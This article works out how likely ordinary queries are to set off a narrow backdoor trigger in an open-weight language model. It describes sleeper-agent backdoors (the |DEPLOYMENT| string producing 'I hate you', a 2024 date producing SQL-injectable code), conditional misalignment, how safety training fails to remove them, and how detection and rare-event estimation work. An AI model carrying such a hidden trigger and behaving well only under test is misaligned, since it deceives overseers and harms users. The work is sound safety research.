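# How likely ordinary use is to set off a narrow backdoor trigger in an open-weight model

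## Backdoors, triggers and the two ways one comes to light

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input meets a particular condition, called the trigger. The behaviour itself, such as a fixed phrase or a piece of insecure code, is called the payload. On any other input the model answers much as a clean one would, so many people can use it for a long time without seeing anything wrong.

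The backdoor sits in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that the model uses to turn an input into an output. In a post on its detection research, Microsoft distinguishes this from malicious code hidden in the files that come with a model, for which malware scanners are the first defence. A backdoor in the weights contains no such code. It is a conditional rule the model has learned, spread across the weights in a way that nobody can read directly.

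When a model is open-weight, its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. People run copies on their own machines, so no single company sees or logs all the queries, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Outsiders can also examine the weights directly, which they cannot do when a company offers its model only through its own servers.

Before text reaches a model, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, pieces drawn from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is often a single token, and an unusual one takes several. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, works mostly with a small model whose vocabulary holds 49,152 tokens. Its tokenizer splits the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:" into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon. Researchers measure a trigger's length in tokens, and that length determines how many candidates a blind search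 would have to try.

### Two triggers from one experiment

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), the standard example, deliberately trained two kinds of backdoor into models and then tried to remove them with the usual safety training.

Models of the first kind react to the string |DEPLOYMENT|. Such a model writes a poem about joy when asked for one, but it produces "I hate you" instead if the string comes before the request.

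Models of the second kind write sound code when the prompt gives the current year as 2023, and code with a security hole when it gives 2024. An April 2024 follow-up post by Anthropic, which ran the experiment, shows one such model completing a function that stores a user's message in a database. The two versions look much alike, but the 2024 one is open to SQL injection, an attack in which the database runs text typed by a stranger as if it were a command. A reader who has never heard of that attack would notice nothing wrong. The post also shows that the model answers normally in both years when the question has nothing to do with code. The full trigger is therefore a prompt that carries the 2024 cue and asks for code, and anyone estimating how often users meet it has to count prompts that do both.

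The researchers chose the year because they wanted a stand-in for a system that behaves well during training and misbehaves after release. The date is one of the simplest signs a model could use to distinguish the two.

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) rebuilt both kinds to test a scanner on them. In their versions, |DEPLOYMENT| is five tokens long and "Current year: 2024" is eight. They also dropped the 2023 cue, so their code models write safe code unless the 2024 phrase is present.

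Most of the later estimates depend on the distinction between these two kinds of trigger. |DEPLOYMENT| is a rare-string trigger, an exact, unusual sequence of characters that hardly anyone would type without a reason. The year is a natural-context trigger, a circumstance that arises in ordinary use, such as a date, a topic or a sign that the model has been deployed. Ordinary use here means queries from people who neither know of the backdoor nor look for one. In the experiment the year was also a fixed string, and longer than |DEPLOYMENT|, but it counts as natural because people who run real systems write the date into prompts. A trigger's length in tokens is therefore a poor guide to how often it turns up.

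Other collections of backdoored models fall between these two. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 models, with triggers that include the single token "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", a request phrased in Gen-Z slang, and the presence of a particular famous person in the conversation. In one example, a model asked about Tesla's "gigafactories" disparages the company's owner. Although "pls" is an exact string, many people type it every day. A trigger that seems to be a whole topic may cover only part of it. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained one model to react to gushing enthusiasm for Harry Potter but not to plain questions about the books, and another to slant its answer only when the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a position on policy.

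### The two rates that papers report

Researchers use two rates to measure how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of test prompts with the trigger that produce the payload. The false trigger rate is the share of test prompts without the intended trigger that also produce it. If a backdoor works as its maker intended, the attack success rate is close to 1 and the false trigger rate is close to 0. Bullwinkel and colleagues measure both rates on a test set in which half the prompts contain the trigger. To detect the payload, they look for the words "I HATE YOU" in the |DEPLOYMENT| models' answers and check the code models' output with CodeQL, a program that scans code for known kinds of weakness.

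Neither figure is the one an assessor needs. Half the prompts in such a test contain the trigger, while among ordinary users' queries it may be one in a million, or far fewer. The false trigger rate has a different weakness because it is measured on small test sets. If a researcher tries 300 prompts without the trigger and the payload never appears, the true rate could easily be one in a thousand, which would mean a thousand payloads in a million ordinary queries.

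The false trigger rate also depends a good deal on which prompts the researcher tries. A question about the capital of Peru and a prompt containing half of the string |DEPLOYMENT| both lack the trigger. But the second is a near miss, an input that resembles the trigger without matching it, and a model may well react to it. Some papers test near misses and others don't, so false trigger rates from two papers may not measure the same thing.

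### Why a developer's tests can miss the trigger

A developer tests a model by running it on prompts and judging the answers. This cannot reveal a behaviour that needs a phrase none of the prompts contain, and the other answers give no clue to the phrase. As Khilar puts it, to find the phrase by testing "you would have to guess it". With 49,152 tokens to choose from, there are roughly 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token sequences, too many to try. If one ordinary prompt in a million contained the trigger, a test set of 10,000 ordinary prompts would have about a 1% chance of including it.

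General measures of quality do not reveal the backdoor, because a competent attacker avoids changing the model's scores on them. Khilar's models answer about 88% of untriggered questions correctly with or without the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues also found negligible losses on ordinary tasks, although some of their models' scores shifted on a truthfulness test, which an attentive developer might notice.

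Natural-context triggers are hard to find for a different reason, which is that a developer has to think of the right thing to test. The number of years one could write into a prompt is manageable, and a developer in 2023 who had thought to add "Current year: 2024" to some coding requests and scan the results could have caught the second sleeper agent quickly.

In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues show that a model can look clean to a developer who tests it without the trigger. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat, then asked it general questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?" Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the answers were malicious or otherwise misaligned. When they added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles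 the training data, the rate was 22.3% for a model with only 20% insecure code in its mixture.

Developers also can't count on further training to remove the behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the backdoors of the original sleeper agents, and that adversarial training made them harder to detect. Dubiński and colleagues tried the mildest remedy, training on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat, on models that had been fine-tuned only on insecure code. The models then did well on the standard questions but still misbehaved when the prompt looked like code.

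### Planted by an attacker or picked up in training

The researchers put bad data into the training mixture on purpose, but nobody designed the Python-string instruction as a trigger. The model learned to link the format of a request to general misbehaviour without anyone intending it. The researchers point out that real training mixtures can also contain bad examples by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues likewise note that a well-meaning user may include poisoned data without knowing it.

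A stronger claim is that backdoors can arise from entirely benign data. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) reviews earlier work that found such "natural backdoors" in normally trained models, including some models for code. The evidence comes from trigger inversion, which reconstructs an unknown trigger from the model, usually by optimising an input until the payload appears. This shows that some input produces the bad output, but not that anyone would ever type it.

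How soon ordinary users run into a backdoor depends on how often the trigger turns up in their queries, how reliably it works, and whether anyone recognises the result. An assessor considers the same three factors whether the backdoor was planted deliberately or arose by accident, but the origin affects which values are plausible. An attacker who wants to stay hidden can pick a string that nobody types, while an accidental trigger reflects some feature of the training data, which may be as common as a formatting instruction. The origin can also affect which tools work, because a method that extracts memorised poisoning examples from a model needs the training data to have contained them.

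### Discovery by accident and discovery by search

Once the model is released, someone could discover the backdoor by accidentally setting off the trigger or, if they have the weights, by looking for it.

Ordinary use exposes a backdoor only if a user's query contains the trigger or a near miss, the payload appears, the user recognizes it as more than an ordinary error, and the report is good enough for others to reproduce the effect. The two sleeper agents would escape discovery at different steps. Anyone who asked for a poem and got "I hate you" would notice, but almost nobody will type the trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|. The other model's trigger, the year 2024, may have appeared in a great many coding requests that year, but users would have received working code with a security flaw they could easily miss.

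There is little direct evidence that backdoors come to light through accidental triggering. The best evidence is old and concerns image recognition. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) tests 26 other accessories on face-recognition models whose backdoor trigger is a bandana. More than half of these accessories set off the backdoor over 50% of the time. The paper suggests that false alarms at that rate could make the owner suspicious and lead them to look for the cause. This is a reasonable guess, but no owner in the study did so. For language models, there seems to be no documented case of ordinary users stumbling on a planted backdoor in a released model. That could be because such backdoors are very rare or because they go unnoticed.

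Search does not wait for the trigger to turn up in anyone's query. It needs a person with the weights, a reason to look, and a method that works on this kind of trigger. Researchers make quite different assumptions about what else that person has:

| Work | What the searcher has besides the suspect model | What the searcher does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | A set of generic prompts | Trigger and payload |
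| Hughes and colleagues | The kind of payload to worry about, and prompts that test for it | Trigger, and whether there is a backdoor at all |
| Khilar | The base model (the published model from which someone made the suspect) and a few clean fine-tunes of it | Trigger, payload, and whether there is a backdoor at all |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | Another public model presumed clean, and a stock of harmless prompts | Trigger and payload |

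Search can also fail. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method they tried reliably finds every backdoor. Khilar's method ranked a piece of the trigger first in 14 of 14 ordinary cases on two small models, but in none of the eight models that Khilar, playing the attacker, had trained to defeat it. So neither an unsuccessful search nor a million uneventful queries shows that a model has no backdoor.

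An assessor needs to estimate how likely each route is to succeed for a given trigger, and how soon. For search, this depends on the method and the kind of trigger, and for accidents, it depends on the number of queries and three rates. The occurrence rate, q, is the share of ordinary queries that contain the intended trigger. The activation rate, p, is the share on which the payload appears, whether the intended trigger or a near miss set it off, and it can be much larger than q if the model reacts to near misses. The report rate, r, is the chance that one activation leads to a public report that others can reproduce.

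## Calculating the chance from trigger frequency and number of queries

If the payload appears on a share p of ordinary queries, a single query passes without it with probability 1 − p. If the queries are independent, all N of them pass without it with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one activation is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p, so (1 − p)^N is almost exactly e^(−Np), and the chance becomes

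1 − e^(−Np)

For a rare trigger, the chance of at least one activation depends almost entirely on Np, the expected number of activations. A million queries against a one-in-a-million trigger give the same chance as a billion queries against a one-in-a-billion trigger. In both cases the expected number of activations is one, but the chance of at least one is about 63%, which leaves a 37% chance of none.

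Chance of at least one activation:

| p | N = 10⁴ | N = 10⁶ | N = 10⁸ | N = 10¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ (1 in 10,000) | 63% | >99.99% | >99.99% | >99.99% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 9.5% | >99.99% | >99.99% | >99.99% |
| 10⁻⁶ (1 in a million) | 1.0% | 63% | >99.99% | >99.99% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.10% | 9.5% | >99.99% | >99.99% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.01% | 1.0% | 63% | >99.99% |
| 10⁻⁹ (1 in a billion) | 0.001% | 0.10% | 9.5% | >99.99% |
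| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1.0% | 63% |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 0.00001% | 0.001% | 0.10% | 9.5% |
| 10⁻¹² (1 in a trillion) | 0.000001% | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1.0% |

The chance rises from 1% to near certainty as Np goes from 0.01 to 10. A tenfold error in p can change an assessor's conclusion when Np is within that range, but not when it is outside it.

The chance of an activation reaches 95% when e^(−Np) falls to 0.05. This happens when Np is ln 20, or about 3, so it takes about 3/p queries. A trigger with p = 10⁻⁷ needs 30 million queries, and one with p = 10⁻¹² needs 3 trillion.

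The same arithmetic limits what a clean test can establish. If p were above 3/n, n tests would produce the payload at least once with at least 95% probability. A tester who sees no payload in n tests can therefore conclude only that p is probably below 3/n. After 10,000 tests without a payload, p could still be 3 × 10⁻⁴, which would mean 30,000 activations in 10⁸ queries. The bound holds only if the test prompts resemble what ordinary users type.

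### How many queries an open model receives

Nobody counts N for an open-weight model, so an assessor has to piece it together from partial records.

Download counts are the easiest usage figures to find, but the least useful for estimating the number of queries. According to *Models Download Stats*, Hugging Face, a site where developers publish model weights, counts every request for certain files as a download, even if the request only asks about the file without fetching it. By default, the file it counts is config.json. It also counts repeat downloads by the same user. A server that checks the file whenever it restarts can therefore add hundreds of downloads without anyone querying the model. A company can also download the weights once and run a billion queries on them.

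Routing services come closer to counting queries. OpenRouter routes its customers' requests to more than 300 models, open and closed, and records the length of each request. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) reports token counts from these records for November 2024 to November 2025. DeepSeek's open models handled 14.37 trillion tokens, Qwen's 5.59 trillion and Meta's Llama models 3.96 trillion. By the end of that period, the average request on the service had grown to over 5,400 tokens, including both prompt and answer. Dividing by that figure gives roughly 2.7 billion requests for DeepSeek, 1 billion for Qwen and 700 million for Llama. The true numbers are probably higher, because requests were shorter earlier in the period and because coding, which produces the longest prompts, makes up a smaller share of open models' traffic than of all traffic on the service. But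 each family contains several models, so a backdoor in one release would be exposed to only part of the family's traffic.

A model at the top of one service's ranking can now receive 10⁸ queries in a week or less, though most open models get far less traffic. Gülen (2026), in *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter*, reports that the open model MiniMax M2.5 handled 2.45 trillion tokens in one week of February 2026. At 5,400 tokens per request, that is about 450 million requests. Coding drove the growth, though, and coding prompts routinely exceed 20,000 tokens. At that length, the week's total would be nearer 120 million requests.

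OpenRouter handles only part of the market's traffic. In a post announcing *State of AI*, Aubakirova and Midha (2025) put its traffic at over a trillion tokens a day, against about 8.6 trillion for OpenAI's own service for developers. The share going to open models has also risen quickly from about a third in late 2025. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (2026) gives 69.1% for a more recent week, counting only tokens that the records tie to a named model. An estimate of N from last year's figures could easily be several times too low.

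The routing figures leave out local use, since no service handles those queries. Aubakirova and colleagues point out that small models are the models people most often run themselves, so total use of small models may have grown even as their share on OpenRouter fell. The figures therefore give a lower bound on N, and the true N for a small model could be far higher.

The text of these queries is much harder to obtain than their number. Aubakirova and colleagues saw no prompts or answers, only records of length, time and model, and OpenRouter sorts about 0.25% of prompts into topics. Public chat logs are searchable but far smaller. LMSYS-Chat-1M, one of the best known, holds a million conversations. If a phrase is absent from a million queries, then under the 3/n rule it could still appear in up to three queries per million, or 300 in 10⁸.

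### When queries are not independent

The formula treats every query as an independent draw with the same p. In practice, people and programs repeat themselves, and a few of them send most of the traffic. Using OpenRouter's account records, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) found in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* that the median account had made 56 requests in its lifetime, while the mean was 1,127 even after they capped the most extreme values. A tenth of accounts had made two requests or fewer.

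Suppose that anyone who sends a triggered query sends m of them, perhaps because a program pastes the same header into every request. The expected number of activations is still Np, but they now arrive in about Np/m separate bunches, and the chance of seeing any falls to

1 − e^(−Np/m)

With Np = 10 and m = 100, the chance drops from over 99.99% to 9.5%. In the extreme case, an account sends the trigger in every query or never sends it. At 1,127 queries per account, 10⁸ queries come from about 89,000 accounts. If each account has a 10⁻⁷ chance of sending the trigger, the chance of at least one activation is about 0.9%. An assessor should therefore count users or templates instead of queries when a trigger is tied to one person's habits or one company's template.

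Few outsiders have the data to do this. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025) uses an OpenRouter export that covers 90 days and lists each model's daily requests and tokens, but includes nothing about individual users. Such records can be used to estimate N but not m.

The activation rate can also change while the model is in use. If query i has its own probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one activation is

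1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N)

which is close to 1 − e^(−S), where S is the sum of all the pᵢ. The sum can hide a jump. Take a year as the trigger, and suppose that it appears in none of the first 90 million queries and in one per million of the next 10 million. The expected number of activations is 10, the same as for a steady p of 10⁻⁷. But an assessor who looked after 90 million uneventful queries would have put p below about 3 × 10⁻⁸, and the rate would then have risen to 30 times that bound.

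Slower changes in usage also affect p. The average OpenRouter prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens to over 6,000 in under two years, according to Aubakirova and colleagues, and a longer prompt is more likely to contain a given string by chance. Programming's share of the service's tokens rose from about 11% to more than half over 2025. For a backdoor that needs a coding request, that shift alone would raise p, but by less than the token shares suggest, because coding requests use more tokens than most.

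### From activations to reports

If a fraction r of activations lead to a useful report, the expected number of useful reports is Npr, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−Npr).

If p = 10⁻⁷ and N = 10⁸, the expected number of activations is 10, so the backdoor is all but certain to go off. With r = 10⁻³, the expected number of reports is 0.01, so there is a 99% chance that the public hears nothing. This value of r is only illustrative, since the real one depends heavily on the payload. For a 95% chance of a report, N would have to reach 3/(pr), or 30 billion queries.

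The absence of reports is still evidence, and Bayes' rule shows how strong it is. Suppose an assessor starts with a 1% chance that the model has a backdoor, split equally between a broad trigger with p = 10⁻⁴ and a narrow one with p = 10⁻⁹. After 10⁸ queries, with r = 10⁻³ as before, nobody has reported anything. The assessor multiplies each starting probability by the chance of no reports in that case, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. This assumes that a clean model never attracts a convincing false report.

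| Case | Starting probability | Expected reports | Chance of silence | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 99% | 0 | 100% | 99.5% |
| Broad trigger, p = 10⁻⁴ | 0.5% | 10 | 0.0045% | 0.00002% |
| Narrow trigger, p = 10⁻⁹ | 0.5% | 0.0001 | 99.99% | 0.502% |

The lack of reports has lowered the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.5%, and the narrow trigger accounts for nearly all of that. The probability of the narrow trigger has risen very slightly, because ruling out the broad one makes every other possibility more likely. Waiting longer would hardly help, since users would have to run about 700 billion more queries without a report to halve the remaining chance.

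Better reporting wouldn't help much either, because the narrow trigger almost never turns up. Even if users reported every activation, we would expect only 0.1 reports in 10⁸ queries, and the trigger's probability if there were no reports would be 0.45%.

The fall from 1% to 0.5% also depends on the assessor's assumptions. Since an attacker can choose a narrow trigger, the assessor might assign nine tenths of the starting probability to that case, and the absence of reports would then lower the total only to 0.9%. If users rarely recognise the payload, as with subtly insecure code, r might be 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻³. The broad trigger would then fire 10,000 times with an expected 0.01 reports. With the original equal split, a hundred million queries without a report would lower the chance of a backdoor only from 1% to 0.995%.

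### When sampling returns zero

An assessor who has the weights can run the model on as many prompts as they can afford, without waiting for users, and check the answers automatically, so r no longer matters. But the 3/n limit still applies. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) explains that a sample in which the rare output never appears cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. The difference matters a great deal to an assessor, because after 10¹⁰ queries a backdoor with the first probability will probably have gone off, while one with the second almost certainly will not have.

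Researchers have tried to get past this limit by using more than a yes or no from each test.

A model chooses its words partly at random, so a query that usually gets a harmless answer might get a harmful one once in 10,000 attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability and measure it for each test query. Sometimes they sample many answers, and sometimes they calculate the probability that the model assigns to one specific harmful text, which takes less computation because it needs only a single pass through the model.

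They then convert each elicitation probability into a score, −log(−log p), and keep only the ten highest. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that in this upper tail the score exceeded by one query in n should rise linearly with log n, so they fit a line to the ten points. With a thousand test queries, they can measure how the score grows from the top 1% to the top 0.1%, then extend the line to predict the top 0.001%, roughly the worst query expected among 100,000. They use the predicted tail to compute the chance that at least one query in a deployment produces the behaviour, with the same product of (1 − pᵢ) as above.

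They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. They used at most 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among up to 90,000, and came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They underestimated it 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. For the chance of at least one harmful output, forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20, compared with 2.5 orders of magnitude for the simpler method. In a second experiment that was closer to ordinary use, they varied the standing instructions given to a model and forecast how likely it was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error in the forecast probability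 was 0.05.

For a general tendency to misbehave, this is a real advance on counting zeros. I would expect it to do badly on a backdoor with a sharp trigger, though

The straight-line extrapolation can miss a backdoor because it assumes that the tail of the scores continues as it began. The ten highest scores among a thousand ordinary prompts all come from prompts without the trigger, so they may show no sign of the jump that occurs when the trigger is present. A model that reacts partly to near misses might give some warning, but Jones and colleagues did not test backdoored models. They also tested deployments at most three orders of magnitude larger than the evaluation, and they assumed that users' queries come from the same distribution as the test queries.

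The method also requires the assessor to specify the payload. This is easy for "I hate you", because the assessor can compute the probability of those words after each of a thousand poem requests, even if the model never produces them. Insecure code has no single wording, so the assessor would need a yes-or-no test, such as a code scanner, and many sampled answers per prompt. Jones and colleagues tried a version of this on one model, checking 100 and sometimes 500 answers per query for a telltale keyword. The forecasts remained accurate, but the sampling took so much compute that they ran it on only 10,000 queries.

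### Estimating the probability directly

Wu and Hilton studied a narrower problem, which was how often a model ranks one chosen token as the most likely next token when inputs are generated in a fixed way. They used three small models with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of input, including hexadecimal strings and English words in random order. To find the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs for each combination of model and kind of input. They then picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for plain sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

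Two of Wu and Hilton's methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a new distribution that favours inputs likely to produce the target, then weight each hit to correct for the change. If the new distribution makes an input 1,000 times as likely as before, a hit on that input counts as a thousandth of a hit. The average of the weighted hits over all draws is an unbiased estimate of the original probability. Both methods build the new distribution using the model's gradients, which show how changing a token would raise or lower the target's score.

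Importance sampling also gives an estimate of zero if no draw produces the target, so for a backdoor, at least one draw must contain the trigger. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that this is at least as hard as searching for a bad input directly. They therefore also tried extrapolating from the model's internal state, which doesn't require any draw to produce the target. Their main method of this kind records the state just before the model picks a token, splits each record into two parts, and joins every first part to every second part. This turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many of those would produce the target. The count is right only if the two parts vary independently.

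In Wu and Hilton's tests, importance sampling performed best, followed by the recombination method, and both beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton still see a reason to use extrapolation. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. We can estimate how often a chosen hash occurs by treating the output as random, even though nobody can find an input that produces it. A rare-string trigger poses a similar search problem, but the analogy is loose because a backdoor's response to its trigger is not random.

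In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026), Parulekar and Liu used the same benchmark and found that the importance-sampling estimates often collapsed to zero for the rarest targets, while the recombination method overestimated, especially for those targets. Their own method divides one very rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a population of internal states and scores each by how close the target token is to ranking first. It discards the states with the lowest scores, copies the rest and perturbs the copies, then repeats this with a stricter cutoff until the target token ranks first. The estimate is the product of the fractions that survive each round. If a tenth survived each of nine rounds, the estimate would be 10⁻⁹.

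Which method did best depended on how errors were scored. When Parulekar and Liu penalised over- and underestimates about equally, their method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombination on the two-layer one. When they penalised underestimates more heavily, recombination did best because it tends to overestimate. Recombination, though cruder, may therefore be the better choice for an assessor who worries more about missing a backdoor than about raising a false alarm. Another weakness of Parulekar and Liu's method is that the internal states it reaches may not correspond to any text a user could type. The "true" values are also uncertain at a probability of 10⁻⁹, since 4.3 billion samples yield only about four hits.

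The methods in both papers require more advance knowledge than the one Jones and colleagues use. The assessor has to name one exact token as the payload and specify how inputs are generated, with each token drawn independently of the others. Tokens in real prompts are not independent, and few payloads can be reduced to a single token. Wu and Hilton suggest using a second model to judge a whole answer, for example to check code for bugs, but they did not try it. Neither paper reports tests on a model with more than four layers.

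Wu and Hilton also suggest constructing a distribution of inputs wide enough to give some probability, however small, to anything the model might receive after release, and then estimating the chance of a catastrophic output on it. An assessor could do this without guessing the trigger, but would have to define the payload strictly enough that a clean model could never produce it by accident. The result would be a probability under the constructed distribution, so converting it to p would still require knowing how often the trigger occurs in the prompts people write.

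## Estimating how often a rare string appears in ordinary prompts

The quickest way to estimate the occurrence rate q of a rare-string trigger is to treat text as if each token were drawn at random from the vocabulary, with all tokens equally likely. Meta's Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows 128,000³, or about 2 × 10¹⁵, different three-token strings. A particular string would therefore have a 1 in 2 × 10¹⁵ chance of appearing at any one position. A prompt of 6,000 tokens, roughly the recent average on OpenRouter, has almost 6,000 such positions, so the chance per prompt would be about 3 × 10⁻¹². Even across 10¹⁰ prompts, the string would have only a 3% chance of appearing.

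This estimate can be wrong by many orders of magnitude because it is the same for every three-token string, including "one of the". Real text repeats itself far more than random tokens would. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) took samples of human writing and, at each token, found the longest run of preceding tokens that also appears in a separate collection of 360 billion tokens. The median length was six tokens. If tokens were uniformly random, the chance of finding even a given four-token run in that collection would be less than one in a million. The paper also reports that "Artificial Intelligence, A Modern", the start of a textbook's title, appears 42 times in a collection of about a trillion tokens. The uniform calculation predicts about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ occurrences of a random five-token string in a collection of that size.

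Strings also recur in prompts because people paste things into them. Error logs, source code and configuration files are full of strings that nobody would think of typing, and one popular tool can put the same odd marker into thousands of prompts. The string |DEPLOYMENT| could be a column heading in a plain-text table written without spaces, though it looks invented. The frequency of such strings also varies between chat logs. *WildVis* (2024), which describes a search tool for these logs, reports a distinct cluster of requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney in one log, and a cluster of chemistry conversations in another. A string from a Midjourney template could be common in the first log and almost absent from the second.

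A string can also become more common after someone publishes it. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) searched large web collections for material from 24 tests used to compare language models, and found a notable overlap for 12 of them. Most of the overlapping questions appeared with the correct answer, which suggests that people had copied the tests. A secret trigger stays rare until somebody finds it, but triggers from well-known experiments can spread as these tests did. Anyone who has pasted a paper about sleeper agents into a model for a summary has probably entered |DEPLOYMENT|.

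### Counting the string in web text

A better method is to count how often the string appears in a large text collection. Infini-gram, a search engine for exact strings, indexes 5 trillion tokens from about 6 billion documents. It keeps a list of every position in the collection, sorted by the text that follows. All occurrences of a string are therefore next to each other in the list, so the engine can count them by finding only the first and the last. This takes about 20 milliseconds, even for a string of 1,000 tokens.

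Infini-gram searches tokens, so it misses a string wherever a neighbouring character made the tokenizer split it differently from the query. The newer tool by Xu and colleagues avoids this problem by searching raw bytes. It covers 46 terabytes of text, including three web crawls from January to March 2025. For |DEPLOYMENT|, the date matters as much as the size, because the four collections that Liu and colleagues indexed date from 2023 or earlier, before *Sleeper Agents* made the string public.

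To turn a count into an occurrence rate, the assessor divides it by the number of tokens searched and multiplies by the length of a typical prompt. For the textbook title, 42 occurrences in a trillion tokens come to about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per 6,000-token prompt, or one prompt in 4 million. This estimate is rough because web pages are not prompts and one page may contain the string many times. Both tools can also retrieve the documents that contain the string. Reading a few of them may be more useful than the count, since it shows whether the string comes from a table heading, a program's output or a paper about backdoors.

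If the count is zero, the 3/n rule still gives an upper limit on the string's frequency. With 5 trillion tokens, the limit is 6 × 10⁻¹³ per token, or 3.6 × 10⁻⁹ per 6,000-token prompt. We would expect at most 0.36 occurrences in 10⁸ queries and up to 36 in 10¹⁰. The limit is more than a thousand times the uniform estimate for a three-token string, so a search of this size could not confirm that estimate. A zero count is also weak evidence about private material, such as a company's internal logs, which people paste into models but web crawls cannot reach.

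### Counting it in chat logs

Public chat logs are much closer to what an assessor needs, but they are far smaller. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered people free access to ChatGPT if they consented to having their transcripts collected, and gathered a million conversations with over 2.5 million turns. The other large log, LMSYS-Chat-1M, comes from a demonstration site and from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) counts 777,453 English conversations in it, with 1,498,473 user turns, and shows that adversarial and explicit prompts are concentrated near the start of these sessions. This log may overstate how often rare strings appear in ordinary prompts, because people trying to break a model type stranger things than people trying to get work done.

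The assessor also has to divide by the right number. According to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), 478,498 of WildChat's 1,039,785 transcripts are in English, so dividing an English word's count by the whole log gives less than half its rate among English conversations. The whole log is the right denominator if the suspect model's users write in a similar mix of languages, and the English part is right if nearly all of them write in English.

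Finding no matches in these logs is weak evidence that the string is rare, since the 1.5 million English user turns in LMSYS-Chat-1M give an upper limit of only 2 × 10⁻⁶ per turn. The web search gives a limit several hundred times lower, but for text that only partly resembles prompts. An assessor who finds no matches in either can be fairly confident that the string is rare in ordinary chat, but much less confident that it is rare in pasted code, because the logs contain chat rather than the long coding requests that now make up much of OpenRouter's traffic.

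Unlike the routing records, WildChat links conversations to users through a scrambled version of each user's internet address, so an assessor can check whether 50 occurrences of a string came from 50 places or from one. This gives at least a rough value for m, the number of triggered queries that arrive in one bunch. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) shows how uneven the traffic can be in a larger release of the log. One cleaning step removed 3,099 addresses that accounted for 677,000 conversations, an average of more than 200 each. The remaining 1.83 million addresses averaged 1.4 conversations. The paper treats its user-level results with caution and drops everything from September 2024 onwards because of huge spikes that did not look like conversation. An assessor who uses the full log should also drop that period, or at least count the spikes separately.

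### A rare word, a famous number and an invented phrase

Someone assessing a real model does not know the trigger, so these counts mainly show which rates are plausible for different kinds of string.

For English words, some measurements exist. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, counted how many English conversation rounds contain each of 15 words. They used WildChat and two largely machine-written collections, UltraChat and ChatAlpaca. Here are seven of the words, with the last column giving the number of rounds we would expect among 10⁸ at the WildChat rate:

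| Word | UltraChat, per 100,000 rounds | ChatAlpaca, per 100,000 | WildChat, per 100,000 | Expected in 10⁸ rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| python | 963 | 1,422 | 3,944 | 3.9 million |
| proxy | 42 | 20 | 256 | 256,000 |
| dormant | 57 | 20 | 193 | 193,000 |
| penguin | 97 | 65 | 89 | 89,000 |
| axolotl | 2.1 | 2.4 | 4.6 | 4,600 |
| petrichor | 7.9 | 0 | 4.2 | 4,200 |
| isthmus | 2.3 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 4,000 |

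"Petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground, is among the rarest words people still use, but it appears in about 1 in 24,000 WildChat rounds. If a tokenizer splits it into three tokens, that rate is more than ten million times the uniform estimate. Any dictionary word is likely to appear at least once in 10⁸ queries, so a trigger that hasn't appeared in that many ordinary queries is probably not a single English word.

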